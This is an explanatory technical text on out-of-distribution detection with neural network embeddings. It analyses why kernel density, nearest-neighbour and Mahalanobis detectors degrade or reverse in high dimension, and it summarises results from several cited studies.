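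The estimate at a point z is wrong for two reasons. A bump of width h blurs the density, which shifts the estimate by an amount proportional to h² when the density is smooth. The estimate also depends on which examples happen to be in the dataset. The number within reach of z is roughly proportional to $nh^d$, so the variance is proportional to $1/(nh^d)$. As *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) explains, reducing h lowers the bias but raises the variance. The expected squared error is approximately

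$$A\,h^4+\frac{B}{n\,h^d}$$

where A depends on how sharply the density curves, and B on its height and on the shape of the bump. The value of h that minimises this sum is proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. Substituting it back gives an error proportional to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$.

As Biroli and Mézard (2024) point out in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, this rate requires the density to be smooth on the scale of h. In practice, its second derivatives must barely change across the width of a bump. The rate also assumes that d stays fixed as n grows.

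To halve the squared error, we have to multiply the number of examples by $2^{(4+d)/4}$. The table shows this multiplier and a bandwidth factor explained below.

| Dimension d | Data multiplier to halve the squared error | Scott's factor for n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 2¹⁷, about 131,000 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 2⁶⁵, about 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.97 |
| 768 | 2¹⁹³, about 10⁵⁸ | 0.99 |

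In two dimensions, going from 5,000 examples to about 14,000 halves the error of a kernel density estimate. In 768 dimensions, a common size for language embeddings, no feasible amount of data would noticeably reduce it.

### What Scott's rule does

The most common way to choose the bandwidth is Scott's rule, which multiplies the standard deviation of the data by $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. With 5,000 examples in two dimensions, each bump is about a quarter as wide as the data. In 768 dimensions the factor is 0.99, so each bump is almost as wide as the data in every direction. Reducing the factor to 0.5 would take 2⁷⁷² examples, or about 10²³².

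In high dimension, even such wide bumps are narrow compared with the distances between points. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 768 directions. The squared distance between two random points averages 2 × 768 = 1,536, so they are typically about 39 apart, or about 40 bandwidths.

SciPy and scikit-learn apply the rule differently. SciPy multiplies the full covariance matrix of the data by the squared factor, so it measures distances in whitened space. Scikit-learn uses the factor itself as h, whatever the scale of the data. If we normalise 768-dimensional embeddings to length one, a typical coordinate is about 0.036, so a bandwidth of 0.99 is 27 times as large. The same rule on the same embeddings can therefore give bumps that are far too narrow in SciPy and far too wide in scikit-learn.

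### When the kernel values round to zero

With standard Gaussian data, d = 768 and h = 0.99, the kernel value for a typical pair of points is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1536}{2\times0.978}\right)\approx e^{-785}\approx10^{-341}$$

Double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero, including about 84% of the kernel values. The values for the closest few examples usually stay above zero, but they also round to zero if the program multiplies them by the Gaussian's normalising factor, which is about $e^{-697}$ here. Every input whose estimated density is zero gets the same infinite outlier score, because the score uses the logarithm of the density. If this happens to all inputs, they all tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

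The usual solution is to work with the exponents. Let $e_i=-\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2/2h^2$, and let $e_{\max}$ be the largest of them. Then

$$\log\sum_i \exp(e_i)=e_{\max}+\log\sum_i\exp(e_i-e_{\max})$$

The largest term on the right is exp(0) = 1, so the sum can't round to zero. For example, exponents of −785, −787 and −800 give −785 + log(1 + 0.135 + 0.0000003) = −784.87. This makes the calculation accurate, but the statistical problem remains because there are still too few examples near z.

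### The nearest-neighbour and distance-to-mean limits

Let $D_{\min}$ be the distance from z to its closest stored example. The sum of the n kernel values is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large, so the outlier score S(z) satisfies

$$\frac{D_{\min}^2}{2h^2}\;\le\;S(z)\;\le\;\frac{D_{\min}^2}{2h^2}+\log n$$

When multiplied by 2h², the score exceeds the squared nearest-neighbour distance by at most 2h² log n. As h shrinks, this gap goes to zero and the detector ranks inputs by nearest-neighbour distance alone.

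With Scott's bandwidth, 5,000 examples and 768 dimensions, the gap is at most 17. In the Gaussian case, the closest stored example is at a squared distance of about 1,300. If the squared nearest-neighbour distances of two inputs differ by more than 17, the kernel density score ranks the inputs in the same order as those distances do.

With a very large bandwidth, all the exponents are close together, and the score is approximately their average with the sign reversed:

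$$S(z)\approx\frac{1}{2h^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert z-\bar z\rVert^2+V}{2h^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the mean of the stored examples and V is their average squared distance from it. V is the same for every input, so the detector ranks inputs by distance to the overall mean and no longer distinguishes separate clusters. Suppose the known data form two equal clusters centred at −10 and +10 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 0 is ten standard deviations from both centres, yet it gets the lowest possible outlier score because it lies at the overall mean.

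If the kernel uses the full covariance, as in SciPy, this limit is the Mahalanobis distance computed without class labels. Ren and colleagues found that this distance performed close to chance at separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

### Where averaging holds and where extremes rule

Biroli and Mézard found two bandwidth thresholds for kernel density estimates when n and d grow together with log n / d fixed, so that the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. Below the first threshold, $h_G$, a few of the closest examples make up almost the whole sum. Above it, many examples contribute and the estimate stays close to its average over all possible datasets. The errors have heavy tails until the bandwidth passes the second threshold, $h_{CLT}$, above which the central limit theorem holds and the errors are Gaussian.

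For standard Gaussian data and Gaussian bumps, $h_G$ is the solution of

$$\frac{\log n}{d}=\frac12\left[\log(1+t)-\frac{t}{(1+t)^2}\right],\qquad t=\frac{1}{h_G^2}$$

With n = 5,000 and d = 768, this gives $h_G$ ≈ 2.7, and a similar equation gives $h_{CLT}$ ≈ 3.2. Scott's bandwidth of 0.99 is far below both. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the thresholds rise or fall as n increases, but its formulas show that they fall.)

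Averaging fails at 0.99 because it depends on examples that the dataset doesn't contain. The estimate's average over all possible datasets comes almost entirely from examples at a squared distance of about 570 from z, but the closest of 5,000 examples is at about 1,300. We would need about 10⁷⁶ examples to expect one at 570.

More data wouldn't fix Scott's rule, because the rule narrows the kernels as n grows. When d is large, the factor is close to $n^{-1/d}$, and substituting this into the equation for $h_G$ shows that it is below the threshold for every n.

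The theory also predicts how unequally the examples contribute. Let $w_i$ be example $i$'s share of the sum. The total $\sum_i w_i^2$ would be 0.0002 if all 5,000 examples contributed equally and 1 if one contributed everything. For Gaussian data and bumps, its expected value is $1-h^2/h_G^2$ when $h$ is below $h_G$. This is about 0.87 at Scott's bandwidth, so a single stored example usually determines the density estimate.

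Biroli and Mézard checked the theory with simulations of 164 examples in 51 dimensions, for which the bandwidth thresholds are 1.37 and 1.61. They drew 100,000 datasets and estimated the density at the same point each time. With a bandwidth of 3, the estimates clustered around their average, as in the classical theory. With a bandwidth of 0.9, close to the value that minimises mean squared error, the average was far above the typical estimate, because a few datasets had an example unusually close to that point and gave enormous estimates. Choosing the bandwidth by mean squared error is therefore misleading in this range.

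They recommend choosing the bandwidth by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the true and estimated densities. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, the best bandwidth by this measure is always below $h_G$. A bump of width h has nearly all its mass about h√d from its centre, and the best h makes this equal to the distance to the nearest stored example. With 5,000 examples in 768 dimensions, the best h is about 1.3. A simulation with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted divergences.

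A larger bandwidth averages over more data points but severely blurs the density. For standard Gaussian data, the expected estimate is a Gaussian with variance 1 + h² in every direction. At h = 2.7 that is 8.3, compared with a true variance of 1. In 768 dimensions, no bandwidth makes the estimate both stable and accurate.

*Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) applies the same tools from statistical physics to a related method, which predicts a quantity by averaging its values at nearby examples. The analysis also requires a sample size exponential in the dimension.

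### A bad density can still rank inputs

Even at the best bandwidth, 1.3, the estimated density at a typical point is too low by a factor of roughly 10⁹⁰. But as with a poorly fitting Gaussian, an error that is similar for all inputs does not change their ranking.

Suppose we shift the OOD inputs in the Gaussian example by r = 8. The dilution formula then gives an AUROC of 0.87 for distance to the true mean. Nearest-neighbour distance depends on that same distance, plus some randomness from the position of the closest example, and a rough calculation gives it an AUROC of 0.84. Dilution therefore accounts for most of the gap between nearest-neighbour distance and perfect detection.

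The degeneracy of the density estimate explains why a kernel density detector offers little beyond a nearest-neighbour or distance-to-mean detector, and why its results can change with an arbitrary choice of bandwidth. The degeneracy does not by itself explain an AUROC near 0.5.

### Do embeddings really fill all their dimensions?

The calculations so far assume that the data vary independently in all d directions. Real embeddings may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. The dimension of that surface, called the intrinsic dimension, determines how quickly nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the dataset grows. Doubling the dataset shortens a typical nearest-neighbour distance by about 8% if the intrinsic dimension is 8, but by only 0.09% if it is 768.

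Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, measured an intrinsic dimension of about 8 for 384-dimensional embeddings of newsgroup posts. For embeddings with 768 and 1,024 dimensions, it was about 7 and 9. If the dimension in the error rate should be 8 rather than 384, halving the squared error takes 8 times as much data instead of 2⁹⁷ times.

The same study tested whether detection worsens as embedding dimension grows. Each test compared windows of 200 embeddings with normal ones. Kaleche altered some windows by reducing the variety of their contents and then restoring their original mean and covariance exactly. The table gives the AUROC of a Mahalanobis statistic and a neighbour-distance statistic.

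| Embedding dimension | Intrinsic dimension | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | about 8 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 768 | about 7 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | about 9 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Neither statistic got worse with dimension, which supports the reply that the number of coordinates matters less than the intrinsic dimension. But these scores are for windows of 200 embeddings, and combining that many averages out much of the noise in the individual distances. A detector that scores a single input can't average out this noise.

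A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't help a kernel density estimate automatically:

- Scott's rule uses the number of coordinates. For 5,000 embeddings with 384 dimensions it gives a factor of 0.98, when a dimension of 8 would give 0.49.
- Whitening can undo the benefit. Averaged over all pairs of stored examples, the squared whitened distance is exactly 2d for any dataset with an invertible covariance, because small random deviations from the surface get stretched to the same variance as everything else. Whitened kernels in 768 dimensions therefore have typical exponents near −785, even if the intrinsic dimension is 8.
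- The surface may be strongly curved. Kaleche needed 160 straight axes to capture 90% of the variance in the 384-dimensional embeddings, so keeping only the top eight eigen-directions would discard much of the data's structure.

### Matching the bandwidth to the change

Kaleche's main result concerns the size of the change that a detector has to find. Suppose the change affects a fraction f of the data and has a spatial scale of ε, relative to the size of the whole dataset. A test based on averages of polynomials, such as means and covariances, needs polynomials of degree at least

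$$\frac{\log(1/f)}{2\varepsilon}$$

With f = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the degree must be at least 15, whereas a covariance uses degree 2. The result doesn't apply to kernel tests, and it doesn't guarantee that a given degree is sufficient.

A kernel test can detect a small, compact change if its bandwidth is close to the change's radius, ε. Kaleche replaced a small fraction of each window with a compact blob of known radius and looked for the bandwidth that detected it best. Over 26 estimates, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to the radius was 1.12, and half of the ratios were between 1.01 and 1.52. The full range was 0.65 to 4.07, because some curves of detection against bandwidth had a second peak near the typical distance between points.

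For the windows with restored covariance, a kernel test had an AUROC of 0.60 when its bandwidth was set to the median distance between points, a common default, and 1.00 when the bandwidth was a quarter of that or less. Such tests compare two sets of embeddings and don't estimate a density, but they share a weakness with Scott's rule. The default bandwidth is based on the overall spread of the data, even though the right bandwidth depends on a change that the operator hasn't seen yet.

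### Using neighbour distances directly

If the kernel estimate mostly measures the distance to the nearest training example, we can use that distance directly and avoid choosing a bandwidth. Using the distance to the k-th nearest example instead makes the score less sensitive to an isolated training example.

The theory for this score also gets worse with dimension. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compare the average density in the region where known data are common with the average density elsewhere. Let Δ(m) be the true gap between these averages for an m-dimensional embedding with N stored examples. They prove that the gap estimated from neighbour distances is at least

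$$\Delta(m)-O\!\left(\left(\frac kN\right)^{1/m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)$$

With k = 10 and N = 50,000, the first error term is 0.014 for m = 2, 0.34 for m = 8, 0.88 for m = 64 and 0.9958 for m = 2,048. If 50,000 points were spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube would need sides of length 0.9958 to contain ten of them.

This is a lower bound with an unspecified constant, so when the error term is large, the theorem guarantees nothing, but detection may still work. Embeddings also don't fill a cube evenly. Reducing m does not always help, since Δ(m) can shrink when we discard dimensions that separate ID from OOD inputs.

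Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that if the density at one point exceeds the density at another by a sufficient margin, the denser point has the smaller k-th neighbour distance. The margin includes the same term, $(k/n)^{1/d}$. The theorem also requires k to be at least $2^8\log(2/\delta)^2\,d\log n$, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, d = 768 and n = 50,000, k would have to be about 29 million, far more than the number of examples. Even with d = 8, it would have to be about 300,000.

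In their experiments, Bahri and colleagues used k = 1 and averaged the distances over several layers of small networks. The AUROC was 0.969 for a network trained on pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the OOD set. It was 0.722 for a network trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, which is lower than the 0.821 obtained from the classifier's top probability. Training with slightly softened labels, which pulls each class closer together, raised the AUROCs for neighbour distances to 0.997 and 0.855. Neighbour distances therefore work under conditions that the theorem doesn't cover, but how well they work depends on how the network arranges its classes.

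Ghosal and colleagues also report better results for neighbour distance than for the original Mahalanobis score. The table gives AUROC with DenseNet-101, a 101-layer image network. The last column is for a network they trained to base each class score on a small subset of the dimensions.

| Known data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours, subspace training |
|---|---|---|---|
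| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 0.826 | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 0.789 | 0.879 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-100, six OOD sets | 0.803 | 0.853 | 0.908 |

Some of the lead over Mahalanobis distance may come from normalisation, because the neighbour score uses embeddings of length one and the original Mahalanobis score doesn't. The gain from subspace training also isn't a clean test of the theorem, because training changes the features without reducing their number, and the detector still measures distance over the whole embedding.

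The choice of network can matter more than the number of dimensions. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) looked for unexpected objects in driving scenes by averaging the distances from each part of an image to the closest three of 100,000 stored features. On the RoadAnomaly dataset, average precision, which summarises how many of the flagged pixels really belong to unexpected objects, was 27.8% with features from a ResNet-50 and 79.5% with features from a small vision transformer. The score based on each network's own outputs reached 28.6% and 56.4%, respectively. Galesso and colleagues attribute part of the transformer's advantage to its multiple attention heads, which divide the features into smaller groups, and suggest a connection with the difficulty of measuring distance in high dimension.

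### Kernel densities on real embeddings

The largest recent test of kernel density estimates on embeddings comes from materials science. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, trained networks to predict physical properties of crystals, such as stiffness, and held out materials with a particular composition or structure as OOD data. The embeddings had 64 to 256 dimensions. Across 264 combinations of network, property and held-out group, a kernel density estimate with Scott's rule had a mean AUROC of 0.518. Its AUROC exceeded 0.55 in only about 10% of the combinations.

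The mean was 0.512 for the distance to the 20 nearest neighbours and 0.513 for a Mahalanobis score with several Gaussian components. Kernel density and neighbour distance gave similar results, as expected in the small-bandwidth limit, but this is weak evidence that the limit applies because all 15 detectors were near chance.

The kernel estimate is not the only cause of these results. For three of the five properties, even a supervised probe trained on labelled ID and OOD embeddings had a mean AUROC of about 0.50, so no bandwidth could have helped. For the other two, the probe averaged about 0.60, so the embeddings contained some signal that a better detector could use. Failure also doesn't require high dimension, since Tran's kernel density detector fell below chance on skin images with only 16-dimensional embeddings.

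### One channel at a time, or after projection

Fitting a separate one-dimensional density to each coordinate avoids high-dimensional density estimation. In *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020) do this for every channel in several layers of a network, where a channel is one learned feature averaged over the image. They store 5,000 training images and choose a bandwidth for each channel from neighbour distances. The score is a weighted sum of the channel densities, with weights from a logistic regression that separates training images from adversarially altered copies.

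They also tested Gaussians and kernel estimates in both forms on a network trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives FPR95. "Joint" means one density for all the channels of a layer.

| OOD data | Joint Gaussian | Joint kernel | Channel Gaussian | Channel kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 15.5% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| Small ImageNet images | 24.3% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| LSUN scenes | 28.7% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
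| iSUN scenes | 29.5% | 33.5% | 7.5% | 6.1% |

The joint kernel estimate was worse than the joint Gaussian on three of the four datasets. Treating the channels separately reduced the average FPR95 from 30.0% to 8.7% for the kernel estimate, and from 24.5% to 9.6% for the Gaussian. Separating the channels therefore helped much more than replacing the Gaussian. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, however, the joint kernel estimate was slightly better than the separate ones.

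Like a diagonal covariance, separate channel densities can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the earlier two-dimensional example, they would rate (2, −2) as more ordinary than (3, 3), whereas the joint Gaussian ranks them the other way round. Erdil and colleagues rely on the logistic regression to account for dependencies between channels. However, it only adds up the channel densities with fixed weights, so it can reduce the influence of redundant channels but can't detect an abnormal pairing of values.

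Projecting embeddings onto a few directions keeps the dependencies among those directions. With eight directions and 5,000 examples, more data again improves a kernel density estimate. However, any shift perpendicular to the chosen directions disappears, however large it is. The manufacturing defects that Rippel and colleagues studied caused such shifts, since dropping the directions with the least variance made detection worse. Adding the squared distance between an embedding and its projection as a second score recovers some of this information, but that distance again sums over hundreds of directions, so dilution can hide a shift in just a few of them.

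## Why a visible difference can leave the distance unchanged or reversed

A person can tell a dog from a cat at a glance, but a detector may give both the same outlier score. This can happen in three ways:

- The embedding doesn't contain the difference. If the network never learned features that separate dogs from cats, both get similar embeddings, and no score computed from those embeddings can tell them apart.
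- The embedding contains the difference, but the score gives it too little weight. Known data alone can't reveal which directions will matter for OOD data.
- The OOD embeddings lie closer to the fitted centre than ID embeddings do, so the detector rates them as more typical than the known data.

Single-domain training, as Yang and colleagues describe it, can remove the difference from the embedding. Dilution leaves the difference in the embedding but gives it too little weight in the distance. Neither reverses the ranking of in-distribution and OOD inputs, but a slightly smaller variance among the OOD embeddings can.

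### How a smaller variance reverses the ranking

Suppose again that the ID embeddings are Gaussian and whitened, so ID scores have mean d and variance 2d. This time the OOD embeddings have the same mean but c times the covariance. The square of each coordinate averages c instead of 1, so OOD scores have mean cd and variance 2c²d. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has mean −(1 − c)d and variance 2(1 + c²)d, which gives

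$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(1-c)\sqrt d}{\sqrt{2(1+c^2)}}\right)$$

With c = 0.9, the standard deviation in each direction is about 5% smaller, which is hard to see in a plot of any single coordinate. In 16 dimensions, the average score falls from 16 to 14.4, and the AUROC is about 0.42. In 1,000 dimensions, the average falls from 1,000 to 900. Since ID scores have a standard deviation of only 45, the AUROC drops to about 0.05, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts almost every OOD input.

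| Variance ratio c | d = 16 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | below 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The last row shows that the same effect helps detection when OOD data vary more than ID data. In both cases, a high dimension turns a small difference in variance into a large difference in score. The value for c = 0.9 and d = 16 is close to the 0.40 that Tran measured on skin images, but the cause may be different.

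The average score depends only on the average of the d variance ratios, so it can fall even if the variance doesn't shrink in every direction. If the ratio is 0.8 in 900 directions and 1.8 in the other 100, the average is 0.9. OOD data can therefore vary much more than ID data in some directions and still score lower on average. OOD embeddings with small norms can also score lower.

A kernel density estimate has the same problem, because the distances to the overall mean and to the nearest stored example both fall when the variance shrinks. With c = 0.9 and d = 1,000, the average squared distance from an input to a stored example is 1,900 for OOD inputs and 2,000 for ID inputs.

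Researchers first noticed this reversal in generative models that estimate the density of the images themselves. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The house-number images have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 0.064 for one such model.

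Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's embeddings works well on the same pair of datasets. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that house numbers varied more than CIFAR-10 images in those embeddings. Whether OOD data have the smaller variance therefore depends on the representation as well as the images.

### When a mean shift and a smaller variance cancel

OOD data will usually differ in their mean too. If the mean also moves by a whitened distance r, the average OOD score becomes cd + r² and its variance 2c²d + 4cr². Then

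$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{r^2-(1-c)d}{\sqrt{2(1+c^2)d+4cr^2}}\right)$$

Setting c = 1 gives back the dilution formula. With c below 1, the shift first has to make up for the smaller variance. The two effects cancel when

$$r^2=(1-c)\,d$$

For c = 0.9 and d = 1,000, this happens at r = 10. The smaller variance lowers the average score by 100, the shift raises it by 100, and the AUROC is about 0.5. Kim and colleagues derive the same condition for two Gaussians, each with equal variance in every direction. The average likelihood reverses when the squared distance between the means is less than d times the difference between their variances.

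A supervised probe trained on labelled ID and OOD embeddings could detect a shift of ten standard deviations along one direction, because it could learn to use only that direction. With a threshold halfway between the two means, it would misclassify fewer than one input in a million.

A large enough shift can overcome the smaller variance. In this example, the AUROC is 0.11 for r = 5, 0.5 for r = 10 and 0.97 for r = 15. A detector can go from reversed to no better than chance to good as the OOD data move further away, so an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't mean that the data have barely changed.

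One remedy for reversal is to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies this idea to generative models. This test also flags points that are closer to the centre than the thin shell where nearly all the data lie. With c = 0.9, d = 1,000 and no mean shift, ranking inputs by how far their score is from 1,000 raises the AUROC from 0.05 to about 0.90.

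With the cancelling shift, the two-sided test also fails. OOD and ID scores both average 1,000, with standard deviations of 44.5 and 44.7 respectively. The two distributions are nearly identical, so no rule based on the score alone can separate them. The 2019 paper also reports failures, and its results vary drastically between generative models on the same pair of datasets.

The Gaussian example shows that even a perfectly fitted density can reverse the ranking. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that this explains the reversals on images. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. The correct density for house numbers should therefore be zero, so they attribute the reversals to errors in the fitted model. The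 same could be true of embeddings. If real embeddings never occur near the class mean, the high density that the Gaussian assigns there is an error.

### An AUROC ceiling that falls with dimension

Kim and colleagues extend the reversal to distributions other than Gaussians. They prove that when certain conditions hold, the highest AUROC a likelihood-based detector can reach falls towards zero as the dimension grows. The conditions are:

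- The features of the ID data are independent of one another. Whitening achieves this if the data are Gaussian.
- The fitted density is essentially perfect.
- In every feature, OOD values have a higher average log-density than ID values under the ID distribution, by a margin Δ that doesn't shrink as we add features.
- The difference in log-density between a random OOD input and a random ID input has a variance that grows more slowly than d². (The paper also allows a similar condition on other moments.)

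The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality. Let D be the log-density of a random OOD input minus that of a random ID input. Its mean is at least dΔ, because each feature contributes at least Δ. The detector ranks the pair correctly only when D is negative, so D has to fall below its mean by at least dΔ. If the variance of D is at most bd for some constant b, the chance of this is limited:

$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac{bd}{(d\Delta)^2}=\frac{b}{\Delta^2 d}$$

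For the Gaussian example with c = 0.9, the ceiling on the AUROC is 362/d. Below 362 dimensions, the ceiling exceeds 1 and so doesn't constrain the AUROC. At 1,000 dimensions it is 0.36, while the actual AUROC is about 0.05. The ceiling therefore proves that a reversal occurs in high enough dimension, but it is a poor estimate of how severe the reversal is.

The condition on every feature is strict. If OOD inputs have the higher log-density only in total, Kim and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the gap falls with dimension, so the AUROC need not fall. The ceiling also applies only to detectors that rank inputs by likelihood. In the Gaussian example, reversing the sign of the score gives an AUROC of 0.95.

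To test the trend, Kim and colleagues split image pixels into approximately independent components and fitted a normalising flow to different numbers of them.

| ID data, then OOD data | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA, house numbers | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
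| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

With fewer components, the AUROC moved towards 0.5 from both above and below, as the theory predicts. But it never rose above 0.5 for the reversed pairs. Reducing the dimension also discarded information, which may account for part of the change.

The paper's main finding is that reversal is rare outside raw images. On 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, the flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the best of 14 detectors. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where it was 0.465 and most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. On ten sets of image and text embeddings, its AUROC ranged from 0.501 to 0.953, and it beat six other deep detectors on nine of them.

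Kim and colleagues also define a "counterintuitive" failure as one where most other detectors do better, each by more than a set margin. No tabular dataset met this definition, but a single better detector with a tiny lead is enough to rule a failure out. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the other detectors. It shows that a high-dimensional embedding doesn't make reversal inevitable, since reversal also requires the OOD data to have a higher average likelihood.

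### What a supervised probe reveals

The Gaussian examples assume we know how the OOD embeddings differ. With real networks, we have to measure whether they differ at all. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, did this with a linear probe, which learns one weight for each coordinate of the embedding and scores inputs by the weighted sum. They trained it on labelled ID and OOD embeddings and tested it on held-out ones. They treat its AUROC as a ceiling for detectors fitted only to ID data, because an operator couldn't build the probe without examples of the OOD data.

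They used two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets were textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's thousand categories. For each pairing of network and OOD set, they also computed the Mahalanobis score after reducing the embeddings by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance. They fitted the PCA to ID and OOD embeddings together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC.

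Writing A for AUROC, we can then split the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis score into three parts:

$$1-A_{\text{Maha}}=(1-A_{\text{probe}})+(A_{\text{PCA}}-A_{\text{Maha}})+(A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{PCA}})$$

Li and colleagues attribute the first part of the error to indistinguishable features, where the embedding doesn't separate the two groups, and the second to irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance. The third part is the remaining error. If the AUROCs were, hypothetically, 0.73 for the ordinary score, 0.85 after PCA and 0.95 for the probe, the total error of 0.27 would split into 0.05, 0.12 and 0.10, in that order.

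On ImageNet-OOD, even the probe couldn't separate the groups cleanly. Choosing the directions using OOD data raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and nearly closed the gap with the probe for the two transformers. The relative Mahalanobis score, which uses only ID data, either improved detection little for the transformers or made it worse.

The chosen directions didn't transfer to other OOD data. For the smaller transformer, the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs significantly worse. An operator therefore can't choose directions using the available OOD data and rely on them for other OOD data. The 10-point gain measures how much the irrelevant directions worsen detection, and a detector fitted only to ID data can't reliably achieve it.

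Li and colleagues also trained a small ResNet on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and in a two-dimensional plot the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. But the plot shows only the two directions of largest variance, so the dogs and cats may still differ in other directions. Without a probe on these embeddings, we can't tell how much of the failure comes from missing features and how much from dilution.

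Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, up to a very large version of DINOv2 trained on internet images. Even with that network, the probe still had more than 5 points of error on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six detectors scored below the probe on every network, and choosing the directions with OOD data would have recovered much of the difference.

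A detector can outperform a linear probe, though. In the first Gaussian example, where the OOD embeddings have the same mean and 0.9 times the covariance, no weighted sum of the coordinates can separate the groups. A linear probe therefore gets an AUROC of 0.5, while the Mahalanobis score with its sign reversed gets 0.95. A high probe AUROC proves that the embedding contains the difference, but a low one could mean that the difference is nonlinear or absent, or that the probe had too few training examples.

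### The argument that distance answers the wrong question

Li and colleagues conclude from these results that the whole approach is misguided, and that a better formula for the distance won't repair it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An OOD detector should estimate whether an input came from a source other than the known data. That depends on the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density.
2. Training a classifier rewards only features that help to separate the known classes.
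3. An unfamiliar input can therefore have the same embedding as a familiar one, and then no score computed from the embedding can separate them.
4. Even when the embeddings do differ, the directions that show the difference depend on the OOD data, which are unavailable when the detector is fitted.
5. Distance measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training. An input can be OOD without being far away, and far away without being OOD.
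6. Some errors will therefore remain whatever distance one uses, and larger networks and datasets reduce them without removing the cause.

The argument also applies to more accurate density estimates. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The correct ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A Gaussian centred far to the left of both groups fits the ID data very badly but gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible, because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie.

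The same conflict appeared in real embeddings. In an experiment with a ResNet-50, gradually replacing the fitted covariance with the identity matrix made the Gaussian model describe the ID data less and less well, but steadily raised its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. This fits the earlier finding that whitening can give too much weight to directions that carry no signal.

Showing the network examples of OOD data during training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put everything else in a third class, with cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for that class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more than bottles and cans do.

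The second premise doesn't always hold, because a network can learn features that training doesn't reward. Pretraining on a broad collection of images also supplies many features that the final task doesn't need. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such pretraining generally improves detection, though some of the gain can come from pretraining data that include the supposedly unfamiliar categories. The network trained on cats, airplanes and trucks is an extreme case because it had only three classes to separate.

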